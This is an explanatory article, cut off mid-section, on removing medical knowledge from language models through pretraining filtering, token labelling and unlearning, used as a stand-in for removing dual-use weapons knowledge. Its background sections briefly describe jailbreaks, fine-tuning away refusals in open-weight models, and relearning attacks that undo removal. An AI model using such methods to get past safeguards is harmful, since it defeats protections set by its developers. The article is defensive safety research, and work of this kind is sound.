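# Removing medical knowledge from language models as a test case for controlling dual-use capabilities

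## Background: taking knowledge out of a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around one. Developers train these models on text about nearly every subject, so the models can also help with work that the developers would prefer they didn't. Knowledge of virology, for example, helps with vaccine research but could also help someone make a weapon. Researchers call this kind of ability a dual-use capability. Some of them want to produce models that never acquire certain dual-use capabilities but stay good at everything else. Dangerous subjects are awkward to study openly, so these researchers practise on a proxy task, a harmless substitute whose results they can measure and publish safely. Two studies from 2026 use the task of removing a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge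 of biology and its general ability.

### Pretraining, loss and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given the tokens so far, it returns a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text (a corpus), compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe pretraining as learning about language and the world through this repeated prediction. The model learns medical facts the same way it learns grammar, without anyone entering them by hand. For example, if many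 articles in the corpus mention insulin close to diabetes, weights that reflect the connection give better predictions, so pretraining moves the weights in that direction.

The measure of prediction is the loss. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Averaging over all the tokens, as Hashimoto (2024) sets out in lecture slides, gives the loss for a whole text. A high loss means poor prediction. Take the sentence "The doctor prescribed insulin for her diabetes", count each word as one token, and suppose that two models give these probabilities to the last three:

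| Actual next token | First model's probability | Loss | Second model's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| her | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| diabetes | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Average | | 1.00 | | 2.23 |

The two models are equally good at English, and the whole gap between 1.00 and 2.23 comes from one medical word. A researcher who has tried to remove medicine from a model hopes to find the same pattern across thousands of documents, with a higher loss on medical text and an almost unchanged loss on the rest. Because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, researchers compare each loss with that of an unfiltered baseline, the same model trained on the whole corpus.

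Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It uses the same arithmetic as pretraining. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also fine-tune the model on whatever texts they choose.

### What refusals and filters leave behind

In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites that decision as part of its motivation.

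Developers add the common safeguards after pretraining. In refusal training, they fine-tune the model on examples of refusals to dangerous questions. If they run the model on their own servers, they can also add filters, which are separate programs that scan questions and answers and block some of them. Both methods leave most of what the model learned in pretraining in its weights. Jain and colleagues (2023, quoted in O'Brien and colleagues) described fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay intact, so that a little more fine-tuning can bring them back.

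One way to get past a model's safeguards is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. Training against such attacks improved during 2025, but sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half of the time, according to the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude from work of this kind that a capability is extremely hard to remove once it exists in the base model, the model produced by pretraining.

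The other way requires access to the weights, which the developers of many models publish for anyone to download. A user who runs one of these open-weight models can leave out the filters and fine-tune away the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind part of the O'Brien study, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that suppressing knowledge after a model has learned it is plausible only where users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors. Researchers have tried to make open models tamper-resistant, so that harmful fine-tuning takes more effort, but O'Brien and colleagues found in their review of this work that attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps. This matters because the most advanced open models are only several months behind the leading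 closed ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Keeping knowledge out, or removing it afterwards

Developers can try to keep knowledge out of a model's weights by changing pretraining, or they can pretrain as usual and then try to remove the knowledge from the finished model. The second approach, called unlearning, has the large practical advantage of working on an existing model, whereas changing pretraining means training a new one from the beginning.

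Both approaches require deciding what knowledge to remove and what to keep. Rathi and Radford call these the forget domain and the retain domain. They want performance to be as bad as possible on the first and close to the unfiltered baseline on the second. This is difficult because subjects overlap. A text on how viruses copy themselves contains information about both pandemics and ordinary biology, and a method that removes more of one will usually damage some of the other. The part of the retain domain most at risk is therefore whatever is closest to the forget domain, which is biology when the forget domain is medicine.

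Whether filtering or unlearning looks better depends partly on who modifies the model last. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for unlearning because users can restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning, while a company that serves a model over the internet can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning and before the model answers anyone. That reasoning is sound for a company that keeps its weights private. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train it after the developer's last change. For those models, the comparison depends on how much further training each kind of removal can withstand.

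### From weapons questions to medicine

Cao and Yang introduced unlearning in 2015, and it gained attention as a response to privacy law, which may require a company to delete a person's data. Most early methods therefore targeted particular training examples or single facts. Li and colleagues later applied unlearning to whole areas of hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge about weapons. To do so, they needed a way to measure that knowledge without publishing it.

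Li and colleagues developed the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. They sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest includes general biology, such as the role of mitochondria, which a model should keep. The highest includes knowledge such as a recipe for smallpox, which is too dangerous to put in a public test. The questions come from the middle level, which covers knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, borders on it or forms a component of it. One such topic is reverse genetics, the reconstruction of viruses from genetic material. Li and colleagues expected a model that does badly on these questions to lack the more dangerous knowledge as well. They did not claim that a model that does well has that knowledge, since it may still be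 unable to combine the facts into the steps that a weapon requires.

The benchmark is still in use. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both pair WMDP with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to check what other knowledge a model keeps. One version of the WMDP paper gives 4,157 questions, but the figures in *Distinguishable Deletion* add up to about 3,670. Li and colleagues also provided an unlearning method, which the same version of their paper calls CUT. Later authors cite the work for RMU, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which disrupts how a model internally processes hazardous text while keeping its processing of other text steady. RMU is now the usual comparison for methods claimed to make knowledge hard to recover.

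In August 2025 two groups reported on filtering weapons-related text out of the corpus before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biological threats with open-weight models of 6.9 billion parameters. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did it at Anthropic for a wider range of weapons. Both groups found that filtering reduced hazardous knowledge without significant damage to other capabilities. Public experiments like these are rare, however. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, attributed this to the time and money they require, which most universities and non-profit groups cannot spare. She added that the large companies could afford them but disclose very little about their pretraining. OpenAI did state, in the documentation for an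 open-weight model, that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the pretraining data.

Rathi and Radford moved the question to medicine, where smaller models give a usable signal. They trained models from scratch, ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They trained some models on the whole corpus. For others, they removed every document that a classifier judged medical (document filtering), or kept the documents and excluded only the medical tokens from training (token filtering). They tested whether token filtering preserves more biology knowledge than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge, and whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models get larger. They also compared filtering with RMU on resistance to fine-tuning, measured how much classifier errors weaken filtering, and checked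 whether a filtered model can still learn to refuse medical questions. Refusal was a concern because earlier work had found that models trained on fewer examples of toxic language were harder to teach to respond to it correctly.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reused the corpus and the choice of medicine, and they call the forget domain the target domain. They wanted to address a weakness in filtering, which gives the model no signal about how to behave on medical text and leaves documents that may still teach some medicine. They trained models of 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters on a corpus from which they had removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. At regular intervals during pretraining, they inserted a step that makes the model worse at predicting the most medical part of the removed text. They tested whether this suppression makes medicine harder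 to learn afterwards than filtering alone does, or than RMU applied at the end. Their measure was the relearning budget, the amount of medical text that an attacker must fine-tune on before the model predicts such text as well as the unfiltered baseline. They aim to make relearning harder while preserving useful capabilities, but do not claim to make relearning impossible.

### Forgetting patients is a different task

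"Medical unlearning" also has an older, more literal meaning, which is deleting patients' records from a model while keeping its medical knowledge. A patient may withdraw consent, or a record may turn out to be wrong or out of date, and a hospital would rather not retrain its model each time. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this purpose from 8,820 published patient notes with identifying details removed. They generated eight questions for each note, 70,560 in all, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the notes and most of the questions. They then applied four unlearning methods, including RMU, to make the model forget chosen patients.

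The two aims lead to very different test questions. Davoudi and colleagues require each question to depend on the details of a particular patient, so that nobody could answer it confidently from general medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford test their models on medical entrance and licensing exams, which require that general knowledge. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, also assume that an adversary will train the model further, whereas Davoudi and colleagues judge forgetting by the model's answers.

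Eroding the medical knowledge that patients' cases share can count as a failure when the goal is to delete individual patients, and as progress when the goal is to remove medicine as a field. Davoudi and colleagues used RMU to remove cancer patients from a model. As they increased the number removed from 5% to 25% of everyone in the dataset, the quality of the model's answers about the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers about patients with other diseases stayed above roughly 0.9. They attribute the drop to the erosion of medical knowledge that the cancer cases share, and they count it as harm because deletion requests from some patients could worsen the care of others who made no request.

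## Why medicine was chosen

Rathi and Radford say they studied medical knowledge instead of dangerous knowledge because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous capabilities. Size matters because an experiment on removing knowledge needs an unfiltered model that has the knowledge. If the unfiltered model scored 25% on a test with four options per question, it would be doing no better than guessing. A filtered model would also score about 25%, and nobody could tell whether the filter had worked or there had been nothing to remove.

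### What a stand-in needs

Neither of the two medical studies sets out a checklist for choosing a proxy task. Their reasons, together with those of researchers who made other choices, come down to five requirements:

- Small models can learn the subject well enough for their losses or test scores to show it.
- Established tests of the subject already exist.
- Doing well depends on specific knowledge, so a model that has never read about the subject cannot work it out from other text.
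- The subject has a close neighbour that the model must keep, which shows whether a method removes more than it should.
- Researchers can publish their data, methods and results without helping anyone to cause harm.

### How small the models can be

Experiments closer to the danger, such as those using WMDP-Bio, the biosecurity part of the WMDP benchmark, take much more computation. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on about 36 billion. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so one of the O'Brien runs took nearly 60 times as much as one of these. Rathi and Radford also needed many runs, because they trained an unfiltered model and three kinds of filtered model at each of six sizes.

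The researchers' models could learn enough medicine for the experiment, but only just. In early experiments, even 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on the relevant tests when trained on the default version of FineWeb, a large collection of ordinary web pages. The researchers switched to FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of the same collection, to give the models enough biomedical text to reach a reasonable baseline. Their document classifier labeled 18% of the documents in that corpus as medical, and their token classifier found at least some medical tokens in about 77% of all documents. This abundance makes the experiment possible, but it also means that medicine is a much bigger part of the corpus than weapons-related text is likely to be.

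Even with the better corpus, Rathi and Radford found that unfiltered baselines below 1.8 billion parameters scored too low on question-based tests to show whether filtering had any effect. They therefore compared the smaller models by their loss on medical text and kept the exam questions for the largest size. They fine-tuned the largest models on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions before the exams, which raised accuracy on unseen questions of the same kinds from 23% to 66%. Without this step, a low exam score might only have meant that a model had not learned how to answer in the required format.

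Glarou and Jaggi followed Rathi and Radford in choosing medicine and gave their own reasons. Medicine depends heavily on knowledge, models of the sizes they could train have measurable medical ability, and biology is close enough to medicine to test whether suppression is selective. Using the same task also let them compare their method with token filtering as a baseline.

Medical knowledge is measurable here only in a limited sense, because accuracy can stay near chance in models as small as the ones studied. The researchers therefore measured the loss on the text of the correct answer. Suppose a model gives a correct one-word answer a probability of 0.20 before an intervention and 0.02 after it, and prefers a wrong answer both times. Its accuracy on the question is zero in both cases, but its loss rises from 1.61 to 3.91. Loss can therefore show a change in medical knowledge in models far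 too weak to pass an exam, but it is a weaker indicator of what a user could do with the model.

### Exams, biology and open publication

Medicine has an unusually large supply of ready-made tests. Rathi and Radford used MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, MedQA-USMLE, which follows the US licensing exam, and the medical subjects in MMLU. Glarou and Jaggi added MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions with answers, and scored their models on 22,974 medical items in all. Other people wrote these questions for other purposes, so a researcher cannot tailor them to favor a particular filter. However, Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in the exams, so their tests are not fully independent of their filter.

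Filtering can only remove what a model would have learned from the filtered text, so it should work best on abilities that depend on particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi define a target capability as one that a model can acquire only through exposure to text from the target domain. Medicine fits this definition well, since articles on history or physics will not teach a model that insulin treats diabetes. Toxic language is a poor fit because, as Rathi and Radford point out, the same words also appear in harmless contexts.

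Medical exams test more than medical knowledge. When Rathi and Radford added practice questions about stories, reading passages and everyday physical situations, their models' multiple-choice scores improved substantially, particularly on tests that require reasoning, such as MedQA-USMLE. A drop in a model's MedQA-USMLE score is therefore good evidence of lost medical knowledge only if its results in other subjects hold steady.

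Biology is the most informative of those other subjects because it is the closest to medicine. A method that damaged all of a model's scientific ability would also lower its medical scores, and a comparison with unrelated text, such as philosophy papers, might miss damage limited to the life sciences. Both medical studies also count virology as medicine, so the removed material includes part of a real dual-use subject.

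Medicine's clearest advantage over weapons is that researchers can publish their work openly. Rathi and Radford released their code and printed their models' answers to five randomly selected health questions, including one about how adults get botulism. They used articles from PubMed, a public database of biomedical papers, for their fine-tuning attacks. Glarou and Jaggi could then run the same kind of attack on their own models. In a study of weapons knowledge, the attack data and the models' best answers would be the most dangerous parts to release, so other researchers would have much less to check.

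### Other stand-ins

Researchers have tried to meet the same requirements in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues picked the WMDP-Bio benchmark because biological risk is a commonly cited threat and unlearning researchers already used the benchmark. It has about 1,200 questions and comes with about 20,000 scientific papers labelled as containing proxy knowledge for biological risk, plus about 60,000 on general biology. Researchers therefore have examples of both the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep. O'Brien and colleagues say they could be fairly open about their data and results because the proxy knowledge is not itself unsafe.

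Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, worked with much smaller models and used two stand-ins. In one experiment they had a language model translate simple English children's stories into Spanish, trained a 64-million-parameter model on both versions, and tried to remove the Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could mislabel a chosen share and measure the effect. Rathi and Radford could not control errors as exactly, because even their best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. But Spanish is too easy to separate from English, because many Spanish words never appear in the English stories, whereas medical and biological texts share most of their words.

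For a more realistic case, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. A classifier sorted the articles by topic, with some errors, as is usual for such classifiers. The subjects closest to biology were medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, whereas the two medical studies tried to remove medicine and had biology as a close subject.

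Other work uses subjects closer to those a developer might restrict. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with separate modules, or groups of parameters, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and computer code. The data for these subjects equals 1% of the main training data. For the smallest model, that is less than 10 million tokens, so the model probably has little to learn from. If dangerous material is rare, though, this small share is more realistic than the share of medical text in FineWeb-Edu.

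Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from the rest of the sequence. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and removed viral proteins from the training data, using a public taxonomy to identify them. They could then compare the models' predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on others. Misuse of these models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, so the ability under study is much closer to the real concern than passing a medical exam is. However, even small models can take a lot of compute to train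 in this field, since every model in the study trained on about 315 billion tokens.

The table compares these stand-ins with medicine on the five requirements.

| Stand-in | Model sizes | Tests | Specific knowledge | Neighbour to keep | Safe to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 61 million to 1.8 billion; exam scores only at the top | Several large exams; loss on medical text | Yes, though some exams also need reasoning | Biology | Yes |
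| WMDP-Bio questions | 6.9 billion | About 1,200 questions | Yes | General biology | Mostly |
| Biology in Wikipedia | 254 million | Loss on articles | Yes | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | Yes |
| Spanish in children's stories | 64 million | Loss on stories | A language more than a body of facts | English, which is easy to separate | Yes |
| Virology text | 50 million to 5 billion | A virology section in MMLU | Yes | The rest of biology and medicine | Depends on the detail |
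| Viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion | Laboratory measurements | Patterns in sequences more than facts | Non-viral proteins | Less clearly, since the ability is itself dual-use |

Other test cases are better than medicine in some respects. WMDP-Bio, virology and viral proteins are closer to the danger, and Spanish gives cleaner control over labelling errors. Medicine's advantage is that a group with modest computing power can test a text model on real exam questions, while also trying to preserve a closely related subject that is hard to separate from it. Biology in Wikipedia comes closest to offering the same combination, but it has fewer exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi had only 454 biology questions, about one for every 50 medical ones. This imbalance suits a study that removes medicine, because most of the questions cover the subject where the researchers expect a large change. It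 also means that they measure the damage to biology, which they hope is small, less precisely.

Rathi and Radford are not fully satisfied with medicine either. They complain that existing evaluations need abilities that appear only in large models, or test whether a model has forgotten certain facts rather than what it can do. Choosing medicine eased the size problem but did not solve it, since they still had to train fairly large models to get a signal from existing tests. They ask for new evaluations that would address these problems.

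### The complaint that nobody wants medicine removed

A model with no medical knowledge would be a worse product, and it could be dangerous for people who rely on it for health advice. It may therefore seem odd to measure progress in safety by how thoroughly researchers can remove that knowledge.

Medicine makes more sense as a choice if the experiment is a test of method. A filter excludes one kind of text and keeps another, and it works the same way whether or not the excluded text is valuable. If a method can remove medicine only by also damaging the model's knowledge of biology, a developer has good reason to doubt that it would separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology. A harmless subject also lets critics repeat the experiment and look for weaknesses.

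Medicine is a fair test only if it resembles the dangerous subject in the ways that affect the method, such as its share of the training corpus and its overlap with related subjects. Public demand for medical advice has no bearing on whether the two subjects are similar in these ways.

The complaint is stronger against claims about whether a removal is worthwhile. These experiments count every fall in medical performance as success, so they don't measure the harm of losing the knowledge. With a real dual-use subject, much of the debate would be about that harm. Medical experiments cannot show how many legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, would lose out or whether society would accept their loss. They also cannot settle how much damage to a model's knowledge of biology is tolerable, because that depends on how much safety is gained, and removing medical knowledge doesn't make a model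 safer.

Rathi and Radford suggest a way to reduce the drawbacks of filtering for companies that keep their weights private. A company could give the public a filtered model and give trusted users a fully capable one, made by teaching the filtered model the missing material instead of training a new model from scratch. They expect this teaching to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. Offering two versions doesn't help with open-weight models, because their developers cannot choose who uses them.

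Some developers of biological models have already accepted a loss of this kind. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Many users of these specialised tools do not need them to model viruses. The same decision would be harder to defend for a general-purpose chatbot, which serves a much wider public, including doctors, students and patients.

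## Drawing the line between medicine and biology

Maiwald and colleagues could look up viral proteins in a public taxonomy, but no comparable record exists for web pages. Researchers who want to remove medicine from a language model must first define medicine, then find the text that fits their definition among billions of tokens.

### What counts as medicine

Rathi and Radford focus their definition on information that could be useful in caring for patients. They list topics on both sides of the line (the rows of the table do not form pairs).

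| Medical | Not medical |
|---|---|
| Clinical information, symptoms, diagnoses, treatments | Psychiatry, mental illness, psychology |
| The medical and pharmaceutical industries | Public health and epidemiology |
| Medical devices and procedures | Pregnancy and childcare |
| Human physiology | Healthcare policy or education |
| Virology, immunology, pathology, disease | Non-medical biochemistry or genetics |
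| Neurology and neurological disorders | Animal behaviour and cognition |
| Medical genetics | Cosmetic surgery |
| | Wellness and meditation |
| | Everyday references to anatomy |

Few doctors would define medicine this way. The definition excludes psychiatry and pregnancy, although psychiatrists and obstetricians treat patients. It includes human physiology, virology and immunology, which universities also teach as biology. An article about a gene in a human disease is removed from the corpus, but one about the same gene in fruit flies stays. Some biology is therefore lost even if every article is labelled correctly.

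Glarou and Jaggi adopted both lists with small changes, such as limiting virology, immunology and disease to humans. They had an open-weight language model, Qwen3-30B, sort documents into five classes: medical, veterinary, molecular biology, organismal biology and other. Only the first class counts as medical. The extra classes let the model label a page on kidney disease in cats as veterinary instead of having to judge whether it is close enough to medicine. They also instructed the model to judge a document by its subject and not by its vocabulary, so a history of a hospital building should not be classed as medical just because it mentions surgeons.

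### Hard cases

Rathi and Radford use the word "virus", which can belong to medicine or to computing, to explain why a classifier needs the text on both sides of a token. The sentences "the virus spread to every ward" and "the virus spread to every laptop" are identical up to the last word, so a program that reads only from left to right cannot tell them apart when it reaches "virus".

Edible vaccines are harder to classify, even with full context. One of Rathi and Radford's example web pages describes how genetically modified sweet potatoes might one day produce vaccines against infectious diseases such as hepatitis B, cheaply enough for poor countries. The definition of medicine includes vaccines, but it excludes modifying crops, which is non-medical genetics, and getting vaccines to the poor, which is public health. Any single label for the whole page will therefore be wrong about part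 of it. Labels for individual tokens can change with the topic, although it is hard to say where the medical part ends in a sentence about a vaccine-producing potato.

Another of their examples is the abstract of a study that simulates an epidemic to compare two types of vaccine. Its subject is epidemiology, which the definition excludes from medicine, but nearly every phrase concerns infection or vaccination. An annotator who follows Glarou and Jaggi's rule about subject and vocabulary would probably keep the abstract, while one who looks for medical terms would remove it.

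Some medical knowledge appears outside medical pages. Botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, is a medical and public health topic, but pages about preserving food also explain how to avoid it. Rathi and Radford asked their models how adults usually get botulism. The model trained after document filtering still connected it with contaminated food, though it named the wrong bacteria. Of the two models trained with token filtering, one gave peer pressure as the cause and the other gave cell division. One answer from each model proves little, but the pattern is consistent with document filtering leaving the food pages in the corpus.

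### A definition drawn from the exams

Rathi and Radford drew their definition mostly from the exams they later used to score the removal, so the scores are partly circular evidence. A drop in scores shows that the filter works on the topics they targeted, but reveals less about medical knowledge the exams don't cover.

However, the definition does not exactly match the exams. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains about 194,000 questions covering 21 subjects and 2,400 topics. The subjects listed in *Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Classification of Medical Subjects* (2024) include psychiatry, obstetrics and gynaecology, and preventive and social medicine. Rathi and Radford's definition excludes most or all of what these three cover. A filtered model can learn the answers to such questions from pages the filter keeps, so a correct answer on MedMCQA does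 not always mean the filter failed.

Two of Rathi and Radford's other measures depend less on the exams. The first is the loss on PubMed research articles. Nobody chose these articles to fit an exam, but the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 remove non-medical documents and then used their own token-labelling method to remove unrelated tokens. The PubMed loss is therefore fairly independent of the exams but not of the labels. The second measure uses HealthSearchQA, a set of health questions that members of the public often type into search engines. These questions do not depend on the exams or the token labels, but the measure is still connected to the labels because Claude Sonnet 4 helped to produce them and also graded the models' answers.

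Glarou and Jaggi have a similar problem with their web pages, because they used one classifier both to filter the training corpus and to sort held-out pages into medical and general ones. If it overlooks pages on dentistry, for example, those pages stay in the corpus and also count as general text when the researchers measure the result. They acknowledge that the classifier may make the same mistakes in both uses, and they rely on outside texts and exams as a partial check. The outside texts include abstracts from bioRxiv, an online archive of biology papers, which can be sorted without a classifier because each paper's authors choose its subject. Glarou and Jaggi set aside eight subjects as close to medicine, including neuroscience, immunology and epidemiology, and treated the other 18 as biology.

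### From the definition to labelled tokens

A capable language model can label whole documents when given the definition, but labels for individual tokens are harder to get. Rathi and Radford derived them from the internal workings of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters.

As a language model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which reflect what the token means in its context. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of features from a large fixed set, with only a few features active for any one token. Many features correspond to a recognisable theme, which a person or another model can describe in words. Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on a late layer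 of Gemma. They found that late layers gave better features for telling medicine from biology, and suspect this is because the difference becomes clearer towards the end of the model's processing.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 decides whether the description is medical. The researchers discard features whose descriptions score poorly in an automatic check. This leaves 600 medical features.
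2. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are unusually active on it, which means at least four standard deviations above their average activation.
3. A token next to a medical token also counts as medical if at least one medical feature is active on it, however weakly. This step repeats until it adds no more tokens.
4. The researchers train a small, cheap classifier to reproduce the labels, and run that classifier over the whole corpus.

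The second step requires two features because a single feature is unreliable. The descriptions vary in quality, and the features range from very broad, such as references to health in general, to very narrow, such as research data about the drug Galafold. A word from ordinary biochemistry may activate a broad health feature without being medical under the definition. Glarou and Jaggi required three features when they rebuilt this procedure to compare it with their own method.

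Rathi and Radford added the third step to label whole phrases, such as their example "insert the catheter". If "catheter" strongly activates one feature for medical devices and another for hospital procedures, the second step labels it medical. The third step's first pass then labels "the" medical if a medical feature is slightly active on it, because it is next to "catheter". The second pass can label "insert" in the same way, because "the" is now labelled medical. The researchers chose the thresholds mostly by looking at the resulting labels, which they describe as good but still somewhat noisy.

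The researchers labelled only a sample of 128,000 documents this way, because running a 9-billion-parameter model over every token in the corpus would have taken too much compute. About three-quarters of the sample were academic and literary texts, including medical papers, philosophy articles and old books, and the rest were web pages. They trained the classifier on 8.2 million tokens from this sample, half of them medical.

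The classifier combines two small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. Together they represent each token as a list of numbers that reflects the text on both sides, which helps with words like "virus" whose meaning depends on context. A linear probe then computes a weighted sum of those numbers to give the token a medical score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. Rathi and Radford considered it an advantage that a linear probe is too simple to learn complicated rules, since a more flexible classifier might pick up accidental patterns from faulty labels. For document filtering, they trained a second probe on the same two models, with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.

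Even perfect labels of this kind would only approximate what the researchers want, because the classifier identifies tokens that contain medical knowledge, while the aim is to remove tokens that make the model better at medicine. These are usually the same tokens, but some text may improve a model's medical ability without being recognisably medical, and the model may learn very little from some medical text. Rathi and Radford point out this gap and suggest that future filters might directly estimate how each piece of text influences the model.

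### Precision, recall and F1

A classifier can wrongly flag text that isn't medical or miss text that is. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are medical. Recall is the share of medical items that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. For example, Glarou and Jaggi used their document classifier at two very different settings and also report a third. The table applies their precision and recall to a collection containing 100 medical documents. The precision in the middle row is calculated from their recall and F1 score.

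| Threshold | Documents flagged | Of these, medical | Of these, not medical | Medical documents missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 54 | 51 | 3 | 49 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Highest F1 | 118 | 85 | 33 | 15 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Loose | 220 | 99 | 121 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

The best threshold depends on how researchers will use the flagged documents. Glarou and Jaggi used the loose threshold to decide what to leave out of pretraining, because a model can learn a lot of medicine from a few documents that slip through. They used the strict one to pick documents for their suppression steps. A general document flagged by mistake does more damage there, because the model is trained directly against knowledge it should keep.

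Rathi and Radford normally used the threshold with the highest F1. On a test set of web pages, their token classifier scored 0.894 and their document classifier 0.941. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.894 would mean that about 11 in every 100 flagged tokens were not medical, and that the classifier missed about 11 in every 100 medical tokens. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the token classifier was tested against labels from Gemma's features and the document classifier against Claude's judgement of whole documents.

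The token classifier reached its score through a series of improvements. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, scored 0.812 on the test set. A pair of models with only 61 million parameters each, trained on FineWeb-Edu, scored 0.880, and a pair with 224 million each scored 0.894. To check whether these gains carry over to filtering, Rathi and Radford set every classifier to flag exactly 20% of tokens, filtered the corpus with each, and trained language models on the results. The more accurate classifiers gave a better combination of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text.

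All these scores measure agreement with reference labels, which can differ between studies. Glarou and Jaggi checked theirs against 300 hand-labelled documents, and the annotator reached an F1 of 0.89. Yet the two studies seem to differ on how much of the corpus is medical, even though they used the same corpus and nearly the same definition. At the loose threshold, Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of all tokens, and 45% of the flagged documents were medical. If medical documents are about as long as others, roughly 9% of the corpus is medical by their labels. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents. A written definition evidently leaves an annotator a lot of room for interpretation, so two teams that both remove "medicine" may remove quite different amounts of text.

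### Why the size of the unit matters

A document classifier could agree perfectly with its labels and still make a poor filter, because most documents contain both medical and non-medical text. At the shares Rathi and Radford report for FineWeb-Edu, the document classifier would flag 18 of every 100 documents. If each document had 1,000 tokens, dropping those 18 would remove 18,000 tokens. Only about half of those are medical according to the token labels, so the filter would also discard about 9,000 tokens of other text.

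The documents that remain after document filtering also contain medicine. About 77 of the 100 documents have some medical tokens, and the filter drops only 18, so at least 59 of those 77 stay in the corpus. In 37 of the 100, more than a tenth of the tokens are medical, and at least 19 of these stay too. Those 19 alone contain more than 1,900 medical tokens. A looser threshold could catch them, but it would also discard whole documents in which up to nine-tenths of the text has nothing to do with medicine.

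A model can learn from even small remnants like these. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, trained on English documents that contained an occasional French phrase, and that its developers could still get some basic French out of it. A filter that works on tokens can remove a sentence about insulin from a company history and leave the rest of the page for training.

Even the most medical documents contain some non-medical text. Glarou and Jaggi estimate that about 71% of the tokens are medical in documents like those they chose with their strict threshold. Across the whole corpus, their version of the token classifier flagged 9.2% of tokens at the threshold with the highest F1.

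### What happens when the labels are wrong

Critics of filtering often object that good labels are hard to get. Rathi and Radford tested how much label quality matters by flipping a random share of their best classifier's labels, from medical to non-medical or the reverse, and training language models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of error. Flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from the classifier's original 11% to about 19% rather than 21%, because some flips correct existing mistakes.

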